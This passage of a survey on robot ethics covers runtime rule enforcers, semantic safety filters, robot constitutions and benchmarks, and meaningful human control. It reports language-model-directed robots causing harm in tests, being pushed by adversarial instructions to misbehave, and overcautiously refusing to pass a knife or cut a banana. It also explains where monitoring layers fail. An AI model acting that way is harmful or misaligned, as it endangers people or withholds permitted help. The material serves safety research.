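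All these tests used simulated sensor readings. De Sanctis and colleagues also tried the training rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, which responded correctly. But the ARI prototype does not yet implement time limits, so it cannot enforce the minute's rest in that rule. It also cannot enforce a rule that requires the robot to alert a nurse if a patient has not woken for a meal within five minutes.

### Supervising a learned policy

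*Reinforcement learning* uses rewards and punishments to train a program's *policy*, which chooses an action in each situation. The policy may be good at its task without having learned any norms. In 2021, Emery Neufeld and colleagues proposed a *normative supervisor* that checks the possible actions before the program takes one. The supervisor uses *defeasible deontic logic*, which represents obligations and permissions and lets a stronger rule defeat a weaker one, much as a SLEEC exception overrides a rule. A theorem prover works out which actions comply with the norms, and the policy picks the best of those.

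They tested the supervisor on a program that plays Pac-Man and must not eat the ghosts, even though eating them earns points. If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor still returns an answer by looking for the least bad violation. It mainly removes options, as the prohibitions in Arkin's governor do, whereas SLEEC@run.time requires particular actions.

Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, used the supervisor during training instead, with the theorem prover determining when to punish the program. The training method treats avoiding violations and doing the task as separate objectives. Neufeld reports that it works whatever the size of the punishment, so engineers don't have to choose penalty weights, which caused trouble for Stanford's cars. A trained policy may still break a norm in a situation unlike any in its training. A filter that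 checks every action gives stronger protection, provided it receives an accurate description of the situation.

### Ethical harm as a hazard

BS 8611, a British standard first published in 2016, gives guidance to the people who build and run robots. It treats ethical harm much as factory engineers treat crushing, by identifying the hazard, assessing the risk and then reducing it. According to BSI (2023), the national standards body, ethical hazards include psychological and social hazards as well as physical ones. The trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* notes that most physical hazards also cause fear and stress. BS 8611 therefore covers fear, which the force limits for robot arms do not address.

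A team applying this approach to the curtains would consider both the embarrassment of exposure and the distress of a refusal. Suppose an undressed user asks the robot to open the curtains 100 times in a year. Refusing every time would badly upset the user on 10 of those occasions, and opening the curtains every time would expose them to a passer-by on two. If the two harms are equally bad, the robot should open the curtains. In a ground-floor flat opposite a bus stop, passers-by would see the user more often, so the robot should probably refuse.

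This consequentialist reasoning could justify a robot that ignores refusals if few people seemed to mind. A SLEEC rule can forbid that outright. BS 8611 is also only guidance, and BSI's *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices* says the proposed measures may not be sufficient in every scenario.

### Whether a robot can enforce a rule about distress

During trials, designers can estimate how often people get upset by watching them and asking them afterwards. But a robot deciding what to do about the curtains has to detect whether the user is upset at that moment. The dressing robot would look for distress in the user's voice and face, and it also receives data from a smart watch.

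*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) applies *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be partly true, to the curtain rule. It scores distress from age, blood pressure, temperature and heart rate. A score is more realistic than a yes or no, but somebody still has to choose the score at which the curtains open. The measurements are also indirect: the effort of dressing can raise a person's heart rate, and a frightened person may sit still and say nothing. Even if an enforcer guarantees that the robot responds to every score above, say, 0.7, the robot may still fail to respond to a person in distress.

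The measurements also raise a moral problem. To protect users from being seen through the window, the robot has to monitor them by camera while they undress. Townsend and colleagues partly address this with rules that the robot collect as little personal data as possible and tell users when it uses emotion recognition.

The rule could instead make an exception for consent, so that the robot would not need to measure distress. The privacy belongs to the user, who can give it up. The robot could point out that the user is undressed, ask whether to open the curtains anyway, and obey a clear yes. It can recognise a yes more reliably than distress, and users would not have to become upset to get their way. This works less well for somebody with dementia, who may agree without understanding the question. A carer or relative who knows the person would then have to help set the rule beforehand.

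### Who chooses the rules

Fewer people have shaped the rules than Townsend and colleagues recommend. De Sanctis and colleagues had four academics review the rules for the rehabilitation robot, all of whom had published on SLEEC methods, but did not interview any patients or nurses. The reviewers disagreed about a rule that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought it protected autonomy, while one considered it a legal requirement, and the researchers agreed that it was a legal requirement. The home-help robot project came closer to the recommendation, because potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to define the robot's tasks.

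SLEEC@run.time could make it easier to give patients a say in the rules, since changing a rule does not require changing the rest of the robot's software. De Sanctis and colleagues suggest that users might eventually negotiate obligations with the robot. Negotiation would suit the curtain rule, which mainly protects the person who asks, but not the smoke-alarm rule in a shared building, because a fire also endangers the neighbours.

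## Robots directed by language models

Experts can write rules for a care robot in advance because they know roughly what people will ask of it. A robot directed by a large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text and usually images, accepts requests in ordinary words for jobs that nobody has listed. Suppose somebody tells such a robot to wash a toaster. The robot could move slowly, keep its distance from people and stay within the force limits in ISO/TS 15066, yet still lower the plugged-in toaster into a sink full of water. Its limits on speed, force and distance don't cover electrical hazards.

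In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) produced failures of this kind on a real robot arm. Controlled by the language model Claude Opus 5.5, the arm dropped a phone into a bowl of water. In another test, the user mentioned a pear allergy, and in the next round the arm put a pear on the plate. Controlled by GPT-6 Astra, it carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Roboticists call such hazards *semantic* because they depend on what the objects are and what people use them for. Without added safeguards, six current models caused harm or a clear risk of it in 9% to 77% of runs on the researchers' benchmark, RoboRisk.

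### Judging, planning and moving

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) divides robots directed by language models into three layers. In the top layer, a language model works out what the user wants, chooses the next step and checks whether it worked. The middle layer contains skills, such as grasping a cup or finding it in a camera image. The bottom layer moves the joints and enforces the robot's physical limits many times a second, without waiting for the top layer. A separate monitor watches for sudden changes, such as a person entering the workspace, and can slow or stop the robot under fixed rules.

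The top two layers form the nominal controller, and the bottom layer and the monitor keep the robot within its physical safety envelope. The new part is a model that evaluates meaning, either the planner itself or a second model that checks the planner's proposals. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* recommends combining a reasoning model for semantic safety with conventional controllers for collisions and force.

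A language model can recognise a toaster, which a force sensor can't, but it may be too slow to replace the sensor in protecting someone's hand. In early tests by Zhu and colleagues, a general-purpose model took about 20 seconds to review a single action. Language models are also unreliable at some rules that ordinary code handles easily. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tested four language models as supervisors of a humanoid robot, and most failed to work out the correct reduced speed when a rule required slowing down. The paper recommends using conventional software to enforce every hard limit that has an unambiguous trigger. Rules such as "do not hand the tool blade-first" have no such trigger, so a person or another system has to interpret them.

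### How a model writes a robot constitution

A *robot constitution* is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers put at the start of a model's instructions. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models write the rules from imagined accidents:

1. The process starts with an ordinary photograph of a home or office, taken by a robot or by a person wearing a camera.
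2. A model that understands images proposes a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes it.
3. The first model invents several situations for the new picture, each with good, bad and neutral instructions. Grasping the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot and wrong for a butler.
4. It writes rules against the bad outcomes, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

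This produces thousands of rules, many of them similar. A merging step goes through the list and adds a rule to the constitution only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and the rule creates no ethical conflict. In the next step, called *auto-amending*, a model looks for a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, adds an exception, and repeats this until it finds no more such situations.

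One example amends Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being, which would forbid life-saving surgery. The amended rule requires the robot to minimise harm instead. This permits the operation, but it also replaces a ban on injury with a calculation of harm. It leaves out the patient's consent, which normally entitles a surgeon to operate.

### Agreement with human judgement

The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark. A typical question gives a scene and an instruction, and asks whether the instruction is undesirable. Sermanet and colleagues based other questions on injury reports from American hospitals, and made some harder by adding details that reverse the right answer. People labeled 1,140 of the 2.9 million instructions, and a model's score is how often it matches their labels, which is about half the time for guessing.

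| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Ordinary test | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's laws after ten rounds of amendments | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The middle column shows results when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying its constitution. The top reported score of 84.3% is the average of the two tests. Under ordinary conditions, the best constitution added only about four percentage points, so it is mainly useful as protection against a model whose own judgement is bad. Amendments improved many of the generated constitutions but made Asimov's laws worse.

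Sermanet and colleagues want people to review a constitution before anyone uses it. The best one has 128 rules and about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, so people seem unlikely to review it carefully. A version with 32 rules and 12,545 characters scored 82.3% and looks like the better choice for anyone who intends to read it.

In live tests, a model objected to cutting a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items, and to cutting an egg because it classed the egg as a living thing. The objection to cutting a banana is silly, but some people do have a moral objection to cutting an egg, and checking whether the model agrees with most raters cannot settle whether those people are right.

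### ASIMOV-2.0 and the 2026 version

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presented a second version with 319 written scenarios, 287 generated videos, and 164 images that are each paired with a limit on the robot. Five people rated each scenario and video, and the researchers removed cases on which the raters disagreed too much. This makes the answers more consistent but also excludes cases where safety is a matter of opinion.

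The best models as of September 2025 identified the likeliest injury in more than 90% of the written scenarios. They did worse at judging how an action would change the risk, with a top score of 74%, and worst at applying limits on the robot's own body. In one task, a robot can lift 10 kilograms with each arm, and the model has to point to the objects in a picture that the robot can lift. Models pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of such tests. On the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury by an average of 0.75 seconds, long enough for someone walking at 1.6 metres per second to cover 1.2 metres.

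In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced the ASIMOV-Agentic benchmark together with a new family of robot models. The benchmark, described in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), tests whether a planner refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. These additions are useful because earlier versions mostly had models comment on a scene rather than run a robot.

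Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the new planner beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. It also identifies when something happens in a video, such as a cup becoming full, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. According to Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, the predecessor had improved on a general-purpose Gemini model in injury scenarios by 6% in text and 10% in video.

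Google DeepMind does not treat these scores as proof of safety. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model in areas where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read literally, this rules out even ordinary tasks such as carrying a glass of water past a laptop, because a spill could damage the laptop.

### Semantic safety filters

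*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke et al., 2024) introduces a *semantic safety filter*, which uses a language model to constrain how a robot arm moves, whereas a constitution can only reject instructions. The robot first builds a three-dimensional map of the scene and labels the objects in it. A language model then lists unsafe combinations of the object in the gripper and the objects around it, such as a cup of water above a laptop. The filter converts each combination into a region of space and uses a barrier function to keep the held object out of it, as the drone's filter kept the drone away from the geofence. The model can also specify slower movement near fragile objects or require the cup to stay upright.

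Suppose the forbidden region is a column above the laptop with a margin of 10 centimetres on every side. The filter slows the cup as it nears the column. If the arm is holding a dry sponge instead, there is no forbidden region, so the filter does nothing. The safe set therefore depends on what the robot is holding, whereas a fixed geofence stays the same.

The margin allows for small errors of position, such as the camera placing the laptop 5 centimetres from its true position. A wider margin would not help with an error of meaning, such as the model taking the closed laptop for a tray, because the system then creates no forbidden column for the laptop. Too many warnings may also crowd the table with forbidden columns and leave no route for the cup. Later work, such as *Embedding Semantic Risk into Distance Fields and CBFs* (2026), extends the approach to robots with a single camera.

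### RoboGuard: general rules for the current scene

Some rules concern the order of events more than the path of a robot's arm. *Linear temporal logic* is a formal language for such rules, with symbols for "always", "eventually" and "until". *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) used it to constrain robots that take their plans from language models. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) introduced RoboGuard, in which a language model writes the formulas for each new scene.

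That model is separate from the planner. It receives the general rules and the robot's map, but not the user's request, so the request cannot influence how it reads the rules. Suppose one rule forbids blocking emergency exits, and the map shows that door 3 is a fire exit. The model might write

□ ¬leave_box(door 3)

where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". Another rule may require the robot to check that a floor is dry before it enters a room. For the kitchen, this becomes

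¬enter(kitchen) U dry(kitchen)

where U means "until". A conventional program then compares the plan with the formulas. If the plan is to fetch a box and leave it at door 3, the last step breaks the first formula, and the program looks for a plan that satisfies the formulas while keeping as much of the original as possible. In another building, the same general rule would produce a different formula.

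RoboGuard reduced the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%, according to Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*. Tests of this kind use instructions that people wrote to make the robot misbehave. In October 2026, *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) reported a comparison in which the developers of a rival method, RuleGraph, reran RoboGuard's 70-case benchmark with a different model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. RoboGuard let through 10% of the harmful requests and completed 73% of the tasks, while a simpler baseline that judges a single plan let through 3% and completed 86%. The difference may be chance, given the small sample, but RoboGuard's logic evidently did not make up for the model's errors. RuleGraph let through no harmful requests and completed every task.

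### Checking every action

RoboGuard reviews a plan before the robot starts, but hazards can appear later. For example, a cat may jump into a laundry basket while the robot is lifting a dumbbell over it. LEASH, a safeguard proposed by Zhu and colleagues, therefore checks for safety at three points. A task gate examines the request together with the current camera images, an action gate examines each movement that the planner proposes, and a commit gate pauses a longer movement just before the gripper opens or pours. At each gate, a small, fast model gives a safety score between 0 and 1, and the software blocks anything at or below a threshold. When a gate rejected a route that would have carried a cup of water over a laptop, the planner proposed a detour.

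The table gives the share of simulated runs, and the number of runs on a real arm, in which the robot caused harm or a clear risk of it.

| Planner | Simulation, alone | Simulation, with LEASH | Real arm, alone | Real arm, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 5 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 3 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
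| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 2 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 |

LEASH lengthened the average simulated run for two of the planners by less than 2%, from 245 to 249 seconds. The results on the real arm are encouraging but limited, because a robot that did harm in 20% of runs would still complete thirteen runs without harm about one time in 18. LEASH also gives the planner a written safety policy. Zhu and colleagues did not test the policy and the gates separately, so some of the improvement may come from the policy alone.

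The four planners with no harmful runs each completed 11 of the 13 real tasks safely. All four failed to move a cleaver around a person's hand and to pass someone a small knife. Some arms moved the knife far away, and many never started. Refusing to move a cleaver near a hand is reasonable, but a kitchen assistant that cannot pass a knife is of limited use. The two GPT models that Zhu and colleagues compared rarely declined such tasks in simulation, so simulated tests can be a poor guide to how a robot will behave around people.

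### Runtime governance

In April 2026, Qin and colleagues proposed a more general supervisor for *embodied agents*, AI systems that act through a body. The agent may only propose actions. Each skill comes with a description of its preconditions, permissions and risks, and of whether the robot can undo it. A separate *runtime governance layer* checks every proposal against the rules for the current setting, then allows, modifies or denies it, or refers it to a person. An action that is acceptable in simulation may need approval in a room full of people. While the skill runs, the layer monitors it and can pause it, stop it, reverse it or hand control to a person. The care robots' rule enforcer uses the same monitoring loop.

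Over 1,000 simulated trials, the layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during a task, the agent continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer. Filters modelled on RoboGuard and on an earlier robot constitution did about as well before an action began, but detected nothing once it was under way.

Qin and colleagues also prove two propositions. The first is that no command reaches the robot without passing the checks, which follows almost directly from the design because there is only one route to the motors. This property is useful, but it does not guarantee that the checks are right, and the 3.8% of unauthorised actions that got through had all passed them.

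According to the second proposition, the layer detects violations during a task at a rate equal to the average sensitivity of its detectors. The researchers set sensitivities averaging 60% in the simulation, and the measured detection rate was 61.3%. This confirms the arithmetic, but on a real robot somebody would have to measure the sensitivity first. Three independent checks at 60% sensitivity would catch 94% of violations, but repeated checks aren't independent if a box blocks the camera's view of the same glass of water every time.

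### Guarantees that survive a wrong judgement

| Guarantee | If the model misjudges the scene |
|---|---|
| The arm stays within its force and speed limits | Still holds, if separate hardware enforces them |
| Every command passes a check | Still holds, but the check may approve a harmful command |
| The cup stays out of the forbidden region | Still holds, but the region may be missing or in the wrong place |
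| The plan satisfies the formulas | Still holds, but the formulas may not express the rule |
| Harm stays below a measured rate | Holds only for scenes like those in the test |

The guarantee in the first row holds in the physical world if the hardware works. The next three cover only the robot's description of the world, so they prevent harm only when that description is correct. The whole system's chance of a semantic accident therefore depends on how often the model is wrong, even if the proof behind the filter is rigorous.

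The chance of an unsafe action is still far too high by the standards of factory equipment. With GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as planners, more than 99.9% of the actions that LEASH's later gates approved were safe. If one in a thousand were unsafe and each task took ten actions, about one task in 100 would include an unsafe action. At four minutes a task, that would happen about once in seven hours of work. Performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. RoboRisk's tasks are deliberately hazardous and many unsafe actions hurt nobody, so the real gap is smaller, but only a very large correction would close it.

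Adding safeguards helps less when they can fail for the same reason. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others may cover. But LEASH's planner and gates use the same camera images and the same written policy, so both are likely to miss a hazard that the policy omits or a box hides. Similarly, heavy spray can disable two of a car's sensors at once.

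When a semantic hazard can be detected physically, engineers can guard against it without relying on the language model. If a robot puts a plugged-in toaster in the sink, a residual-current device cuts the power within a fraction of a second, however the robot labeled the toaster. No similar safeguard protects a person with a pear allergy, who depends on the model retaining what they told it.

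## Does obeying a constraint make a robot ethical?

Even a robot that never misjudged a scene could obey all its constraints and still act wrongly, because a safe set limits which states may occur, while a moral constraint limits what a particular agent may do.

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known account of such limits in 1974 and called them *side constraints*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, he based them on the fact that people lead separate lives. A person may sensibly accept an hour of pain at the dentist to avoid a month of toothache, because the same person also gets the relief. But if one person suffers so that another benefits, the first gets nothing in return. Nozick concluded that nobody may sacrifice one person for others, even to reduce the number of people who suffer the same wrong. He called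 the view he rejected a "utilitarianism of rights", according to a University at Buffalo course module.

The encyclopedia objects that Nozick made his case too easy by assuming his opponents believe in a social being whose welfare they want to increase. They can instead hold that less suffering is better, whoever bears it. His argument therefore explains why someone might accept side constraints but does not refute those who don't.

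### Three workers and a hijacked truck

Suppose an attacker uses radio to take over a driverless truck in a freight yard and steers it at two workers, Anna and Ben. A yard robot can ram the truck aside, but the truck will then kill a third worker, Carla.

| Robot's action | Who dies | Who dies but would have lived without the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | Anna and Ben | Nobody |
| Rams the truck | Carla | Carla |

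If the designers' safe set excludes every state in which a worker is dead, the problem is infeasible, because a worker dies whatever the robot does. Adding a penalty for each death would make the robot ram the truck, since one death carries a smaller penalty than two. Nozick's constraint forbids ramming, so a robot that obeyed it would stand still.

No list of acceptable outcomes can express Nozick's version. Suppose the attacker had aimed at Carla alone and the robot had stood still. Carla would be dead and the other two alive, exactly as after the ramming, but the robot would not have killed anyone. To tell these cases apart, the controller has to compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Let D(u) be the people who die if the robot carries out command u, and D₀ the people who would die if the robot were not there. The robot kills

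K(u) = everyone in D(u) who is not in D₀

and the side constraint requires K(u) to be empty.

An engineer could make the moral constraint look like an ordinary safe set by adding a running count of these killings, k, to the robot's state and defining the safe set as k = 0. But after one killing, k could never return to zero, so the robot would have no permitted command, even though it would still matter whether it killed anyone else. A better rule is that no command may increase k. This also stops a planner from killing one person now to avoid killing two later.

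The count depends on a comparison with a yard without the robot, and that comparison sometimes gives the wrong answer. If a care robot catches a slipping patient and then lets go, the count stays at zero because the patient would have fallen without the robot too. Yet any nurse would say that the robot dropped the patient. Comparing instead with a robot that gives no new command would fix this case but would excuse a car that kept going towards a pedestrian.

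The controller would also need to record facts that a position sensor cannot supply:

- *Consent.* People can waive their rights, as boxers do when they agree to a match.
- *Provocation.* Nozick's basic example is a right against unprovoked killing, so an attacker sitting in the truck would have a weaker claim than Carla.
- *The victim's role in the plan.* Many people distinguish between harming somebody as a side effect and using somebody as a means.

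*Controlling Smart Technology* (Murray, Rushby and Sanchez, 2022) illustrates the last distinction with the trolley problem. Most people would divert a runaway tram from five people towards one, but would not push someone in front of it to stop it. Ramming the truck resembles diverting the tram, so most people would probably allow it, but a strict side constraint forbids it. Suppose instead that the truck brakes automatically when it detects a person close ahead, and the robot could save Anna and Ben only by shoving Carla into the truck's path. A simulator could detect the difference by removing Carla and running each plan again. Ramming would still save Anna and Ben, but the shoving plan would fail because it relies on Carla to make the truck brake.

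Some people would drop a constraint against killing if enough lives were at stake. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticises Nozick's defence of such constraints for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". A designer who agreed could let the robot kill one person to save a thousand, but not to save two. The constraint would then be soft, but the controller would still have to distinguish the deaths it caused from those it failed to prevent.

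### Doing harm and allowing it

Most safe sets in engineering are closer to Nozick's view than the freight yard's safe set is, because they concern the distance between a person and the robot itself. A hospital robot that keeps a metre away from people can obey its limits while somebody lies unconscious at the other end of the corridor. But these limits apply to distance rather than conduct, so a visitor who walks up to a parked robot takes the system out of its safe set even though the robot has done nothing.

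Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, object that a robot built only for safety will not push anyone into a river but will not try to rescue anyone from it either. Nozick's rights would not require a rescue, since they only restrict what others may do to a person. Most people, however, accept a duty to rescue when it places little burden on the rescuer. If designers added "a person in the river" to the forbidden states, the robot would have to attempt every rescue it could manage, whatever else it was doing. A duty to rescue therefore needs limits, for example on the burden to the rescuer and the distance to the person in danger.

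Sometimes a robot has to harm a person to help the same person. Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, two founders of machine ethics, give the example of a robot that pushes a child over to stop him running in front of a speeding car. A ban on pushing people would forbid this, but Nozick's argument about separate lives would not, because the child who is bruised is also the one who benefits. The argument would apply if the robot pushed over a bystander to reach the child, because the bystander would be hurt for someone else's benefit.

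### Infeasibility and moral dilemmas

Pomona College's notes on Nozick discuss a sheriff who could save several innocent people by killing one. The notes conclude that he faces no dilemma, because a side constraint forbids him to kill and none requires him to save the others. In control terms, a set of prohibitions is feasible whenever the machine can satisfy all of them by doing nothing, as an armed drone usually can by holding its fire.

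A moving car cannot do nothing in this sense. If its brakes fail and it must either hit two people or steer into a third, every command kills somebody who would have lived without the car. An optimiser with Nozick's constraint would find no solution. It would also find none if a programmer had typed a minimum distance of 10 metres instead of 1, so infeasibility alone does not show that a situation is morally difficult.

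A moral dilemma also differs from an infeasible problem because an obligation can remain after the choice is made. A doctor who misses an appointment because she is treating an accident victim still owes the other patient an apology, even if she chose correctly. Once an optimiser has relaxed a constraint and found a command, it has nothing left to solve. But the slack variable records which rule the robot broke and by how much, and a company could use that record to decide whom to compensate.

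Somebody may also have created the dilemma. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, recall a philosophical example in which a captain tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will be. On one analysis, the captain is responsible for the outcome, having set up the choice. A company that sends out a car with worn brakes is in a similar position. After a crash, investigators should therefore ask why the car had no acceptable option, as well as which option it took.

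The philosopher Alejandro Rosas wants the law to determine what a car does in dilemmas that nobody could have prevented, because any choice will look unethical to somebody. He makes this argument in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), which also includes the Andersons' example of the child.

### The dispute over artificial moral agents

An *artificial moral agent* is a machine that makes moral judgements without a person involved at the time. van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, argue that nobody has given a good reason to build one. People already make dangerous machines safe with guards and sensors, such as the sensor that stops a lift door closing on somebody. A machine can also work in a life-and-death setting without making moral decisions. Corti, their example, is software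 that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack and leaves the decision to the human operator.

Engineers who cannot predict what a complex machine will do can restrict where it operates. Nobody knows which move the program AlphaGo will make next, but this is harmless because it only plays the board game Go. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also find it contradictory to argue that robots need morality because they are unpredictable, and then expect the public to trust them. Calling a robot "moral" may lead people to believe it cares about them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics, and would call other robots "safe robots".

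Rosas partly agrees. He thinks designers can do all the moral reasoning for present-day robots and give them rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x", much as they do for cash machines. On this view, obeying a constraint is enough for practical purposes, but he thinks it will stop being enough if robots come to understand any kind of situation and move about freely.

Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is already too narrow a goal when doing nothing allows harm, when one person's safety conflicts with another's, or when safety conflicts with another value. If a patient refuses her medicine, the safest robot might insist, but a good carer would usually respect her decision. Restricting where machines operate also has a moral downside. Keeping driverless cars in areas closed to other traffic and pedestrians would leave people exposed to the dangers of human driving everywhere else.

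Both sides discuss a car that won't start if it detects alcohol on the driver's breath. A woman who has been drinking needs the car to escape a violent partner. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that it is often unclear what a moral machine should do. Formosa and Ryan answer that a car with a fixed rule cannot even take her reasons into account. The example does count against the fixed rule, but an emergency override that starts the engine and alerts the police would let her leave and still discourage ordinary drunk driving, without requiring the car to make moral judgments.

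If a machine does reason about ethics, it is hard to test whether it reasons well. Winfield and colleagues describe an "Ethical Turing Test" in which the Andersons asked five ethicists whether they agreed with a program's decisions. Agreement ranged from 75% to 100% across subjects, and was lowest on whether a carer should accept a patient's decision about treatment. The test compares conclusions, so a program could pass by reaching the right answers for poor reasons. Murray and colleagues hope that machines might learn something like *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, because programming a response to every moral problem in advance may be impossible. They admit it would be hard to formalise, and they also want verified safeguards underneath.

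Adam Poulsen, who designs care robots, proposes a compromise. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that lets an impatient user take control but locks the controls if the user is about to hit something. He considers giving the user more freedom an ethical decision. In control terms, the wheelchair has a safety filter and a setting for the user's preferences, so it needs no moral reasoning that would be unfamiliar to an engineer. The compromise works because the safety rule always takes priority, but it doesn't settle whose safety comes first when two people's safety conflicts. For those cases, somebody has to either set a priority in advance or let the machine work one out.

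Winfield, in the same collection of replies, calls the proposed moratorium premature because nobody had begun to develop such agents commercially. The Andersons want machines that make ethical decisions but would still blame the designers and builders for bad ones. This leads to a third position, that morality belongs to the people and institutions around the machine, however sophisticated its software.

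### Meaningful human control of one car

Campaigners against autonomous weapons introduced the term *meaningful human control* without defining it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for it and extended it to other machines. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. Under the *tracing* condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects.

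When a driverless car follows a cyclist on a narrow street, the relevant reasons come mainly from traffic law and the cyclist's safety, not from the passenger's wish to get home. To satisfy tracking, the car must adjust its behaviour to those reasons, for example by waiting if the cyclist starts to wobble. A good safety record does not prove that the car does this, because it might be responding to the wrong thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A car that recognised cyclists by their bright jackets could similarly pass hundreds safely and then hit one in a grey coat.

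Tracing concerns the people. An engineer satisfies it if she knows that the camera loses cyclists in low sun and accepts responsibility for letting the car drive then. She does not have to be in the car or watch it remotely. Meaningful control therefore differs from always having a person "in the loop", because somebody who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls little.

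Calvert and Mecacci (2020), in *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, turned both conditions into numbers for a car overtaking a cyclist:

control = tracking + tracing

Tracking adds a score for safety, which depends on the space around the car and its speed, to a score for making good progress. Tracing multiplies the knowledge and the capacity of the driver or vehicle, based on experience and past mistakes. All four scores lie between 0 and 1. The car overtakes when

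2 × knowledge × capacity × safety > progress

The progress score falls as the car waits. With knowledge and capacity both at 0.9, the car needs a safety score of 0.49 when progress is at 0.8, but only 0.25 when progress has fallen to 0.4. The longer the car waits, the smaller the margin it accepts. Human drivers do this too, but a cyclist needs the same amount of room however long the car behind has waited.

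In 200 simulated encounters, the car overtook more quickly and had fewer near misses as it gained experience. But the formula doesn't measure meaningful control. Calvert and Mecacci add the scores for tracking and tracing, a choice they call arbitrary and report no evidence for or against. As a result, a car with 1.5 for tracking and 0 for tracing scores higher than one with 0.7 for each. If both conditions are necessary, a high score on one should not make up for failing the other. They also leave out law and social norms, and assume that the people involved understand their responsibility, which is half of what tracing is supposed to establish.

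Meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot obey the laws of war but uses it anyway to gain a military advantage. The commander is in control and therefore guilty.

### Responsibility gaps

*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines a *responsibility gap* as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible. Suppose the engineer knows that the camera works poorly in low sun but assumes that the car's owner will watch the road. The owner accepts responsibility for the car but believes that it can detect cyclists in any light. If the car hits a cyclist at sunset, nobody both understood the danger and expected to be held responsible for it. This adapts an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility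 to commanders who overestimate what it can do.

Better software is only one way to close this gap. The manufacturer could train owners and test what they have learned, or accept responsibility itself and stop the car from driving into low sun. The city could build a separate cycle lane so that the situation would not arise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven stress that tracing should prevent harm as well as identify someone to blame. Appointing a manager to take the blame would satisfy the tracing condition only if the manager understood the system and could change it.

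Formosa and Ryan doubt that responsibility has to rest with one person. They compare a robot's owner to a dog owner, who may be responsible for a bite without fully controlling the dog, and suggest that owners and developers share responsibility. Compulsory insurance could compensate victims, though it would not satisfy those who want somebody punished. The dog comparison suits developers better than robot owners, because a dog's owner can train it or put it on a lead, but most people who buy a driverless car cannot change how it drives.

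### The ethical regulator theorem

Mick Ashby proposed his *ethical regulator theorem* in *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020). The theorem lists nine requirements that he considers necessary and sufficient for a regulator (a machine, person or organisation) to be both effective and ethical. The right-hand column applies them to the car behind the cyclist.

| Requirement | For the car |
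|---|---|
| Purpose | A clear order of priority between its goals, such as punctuality and comfort |
| Truth | Reliable information about where the cyclist is |
| Variety | Enough possible responses, such as waiting, slowing and overtaking |
| Predictability | A good estimate of where the cyclist will be in three seconds |
| Intelligence | The ability to choose the best response |
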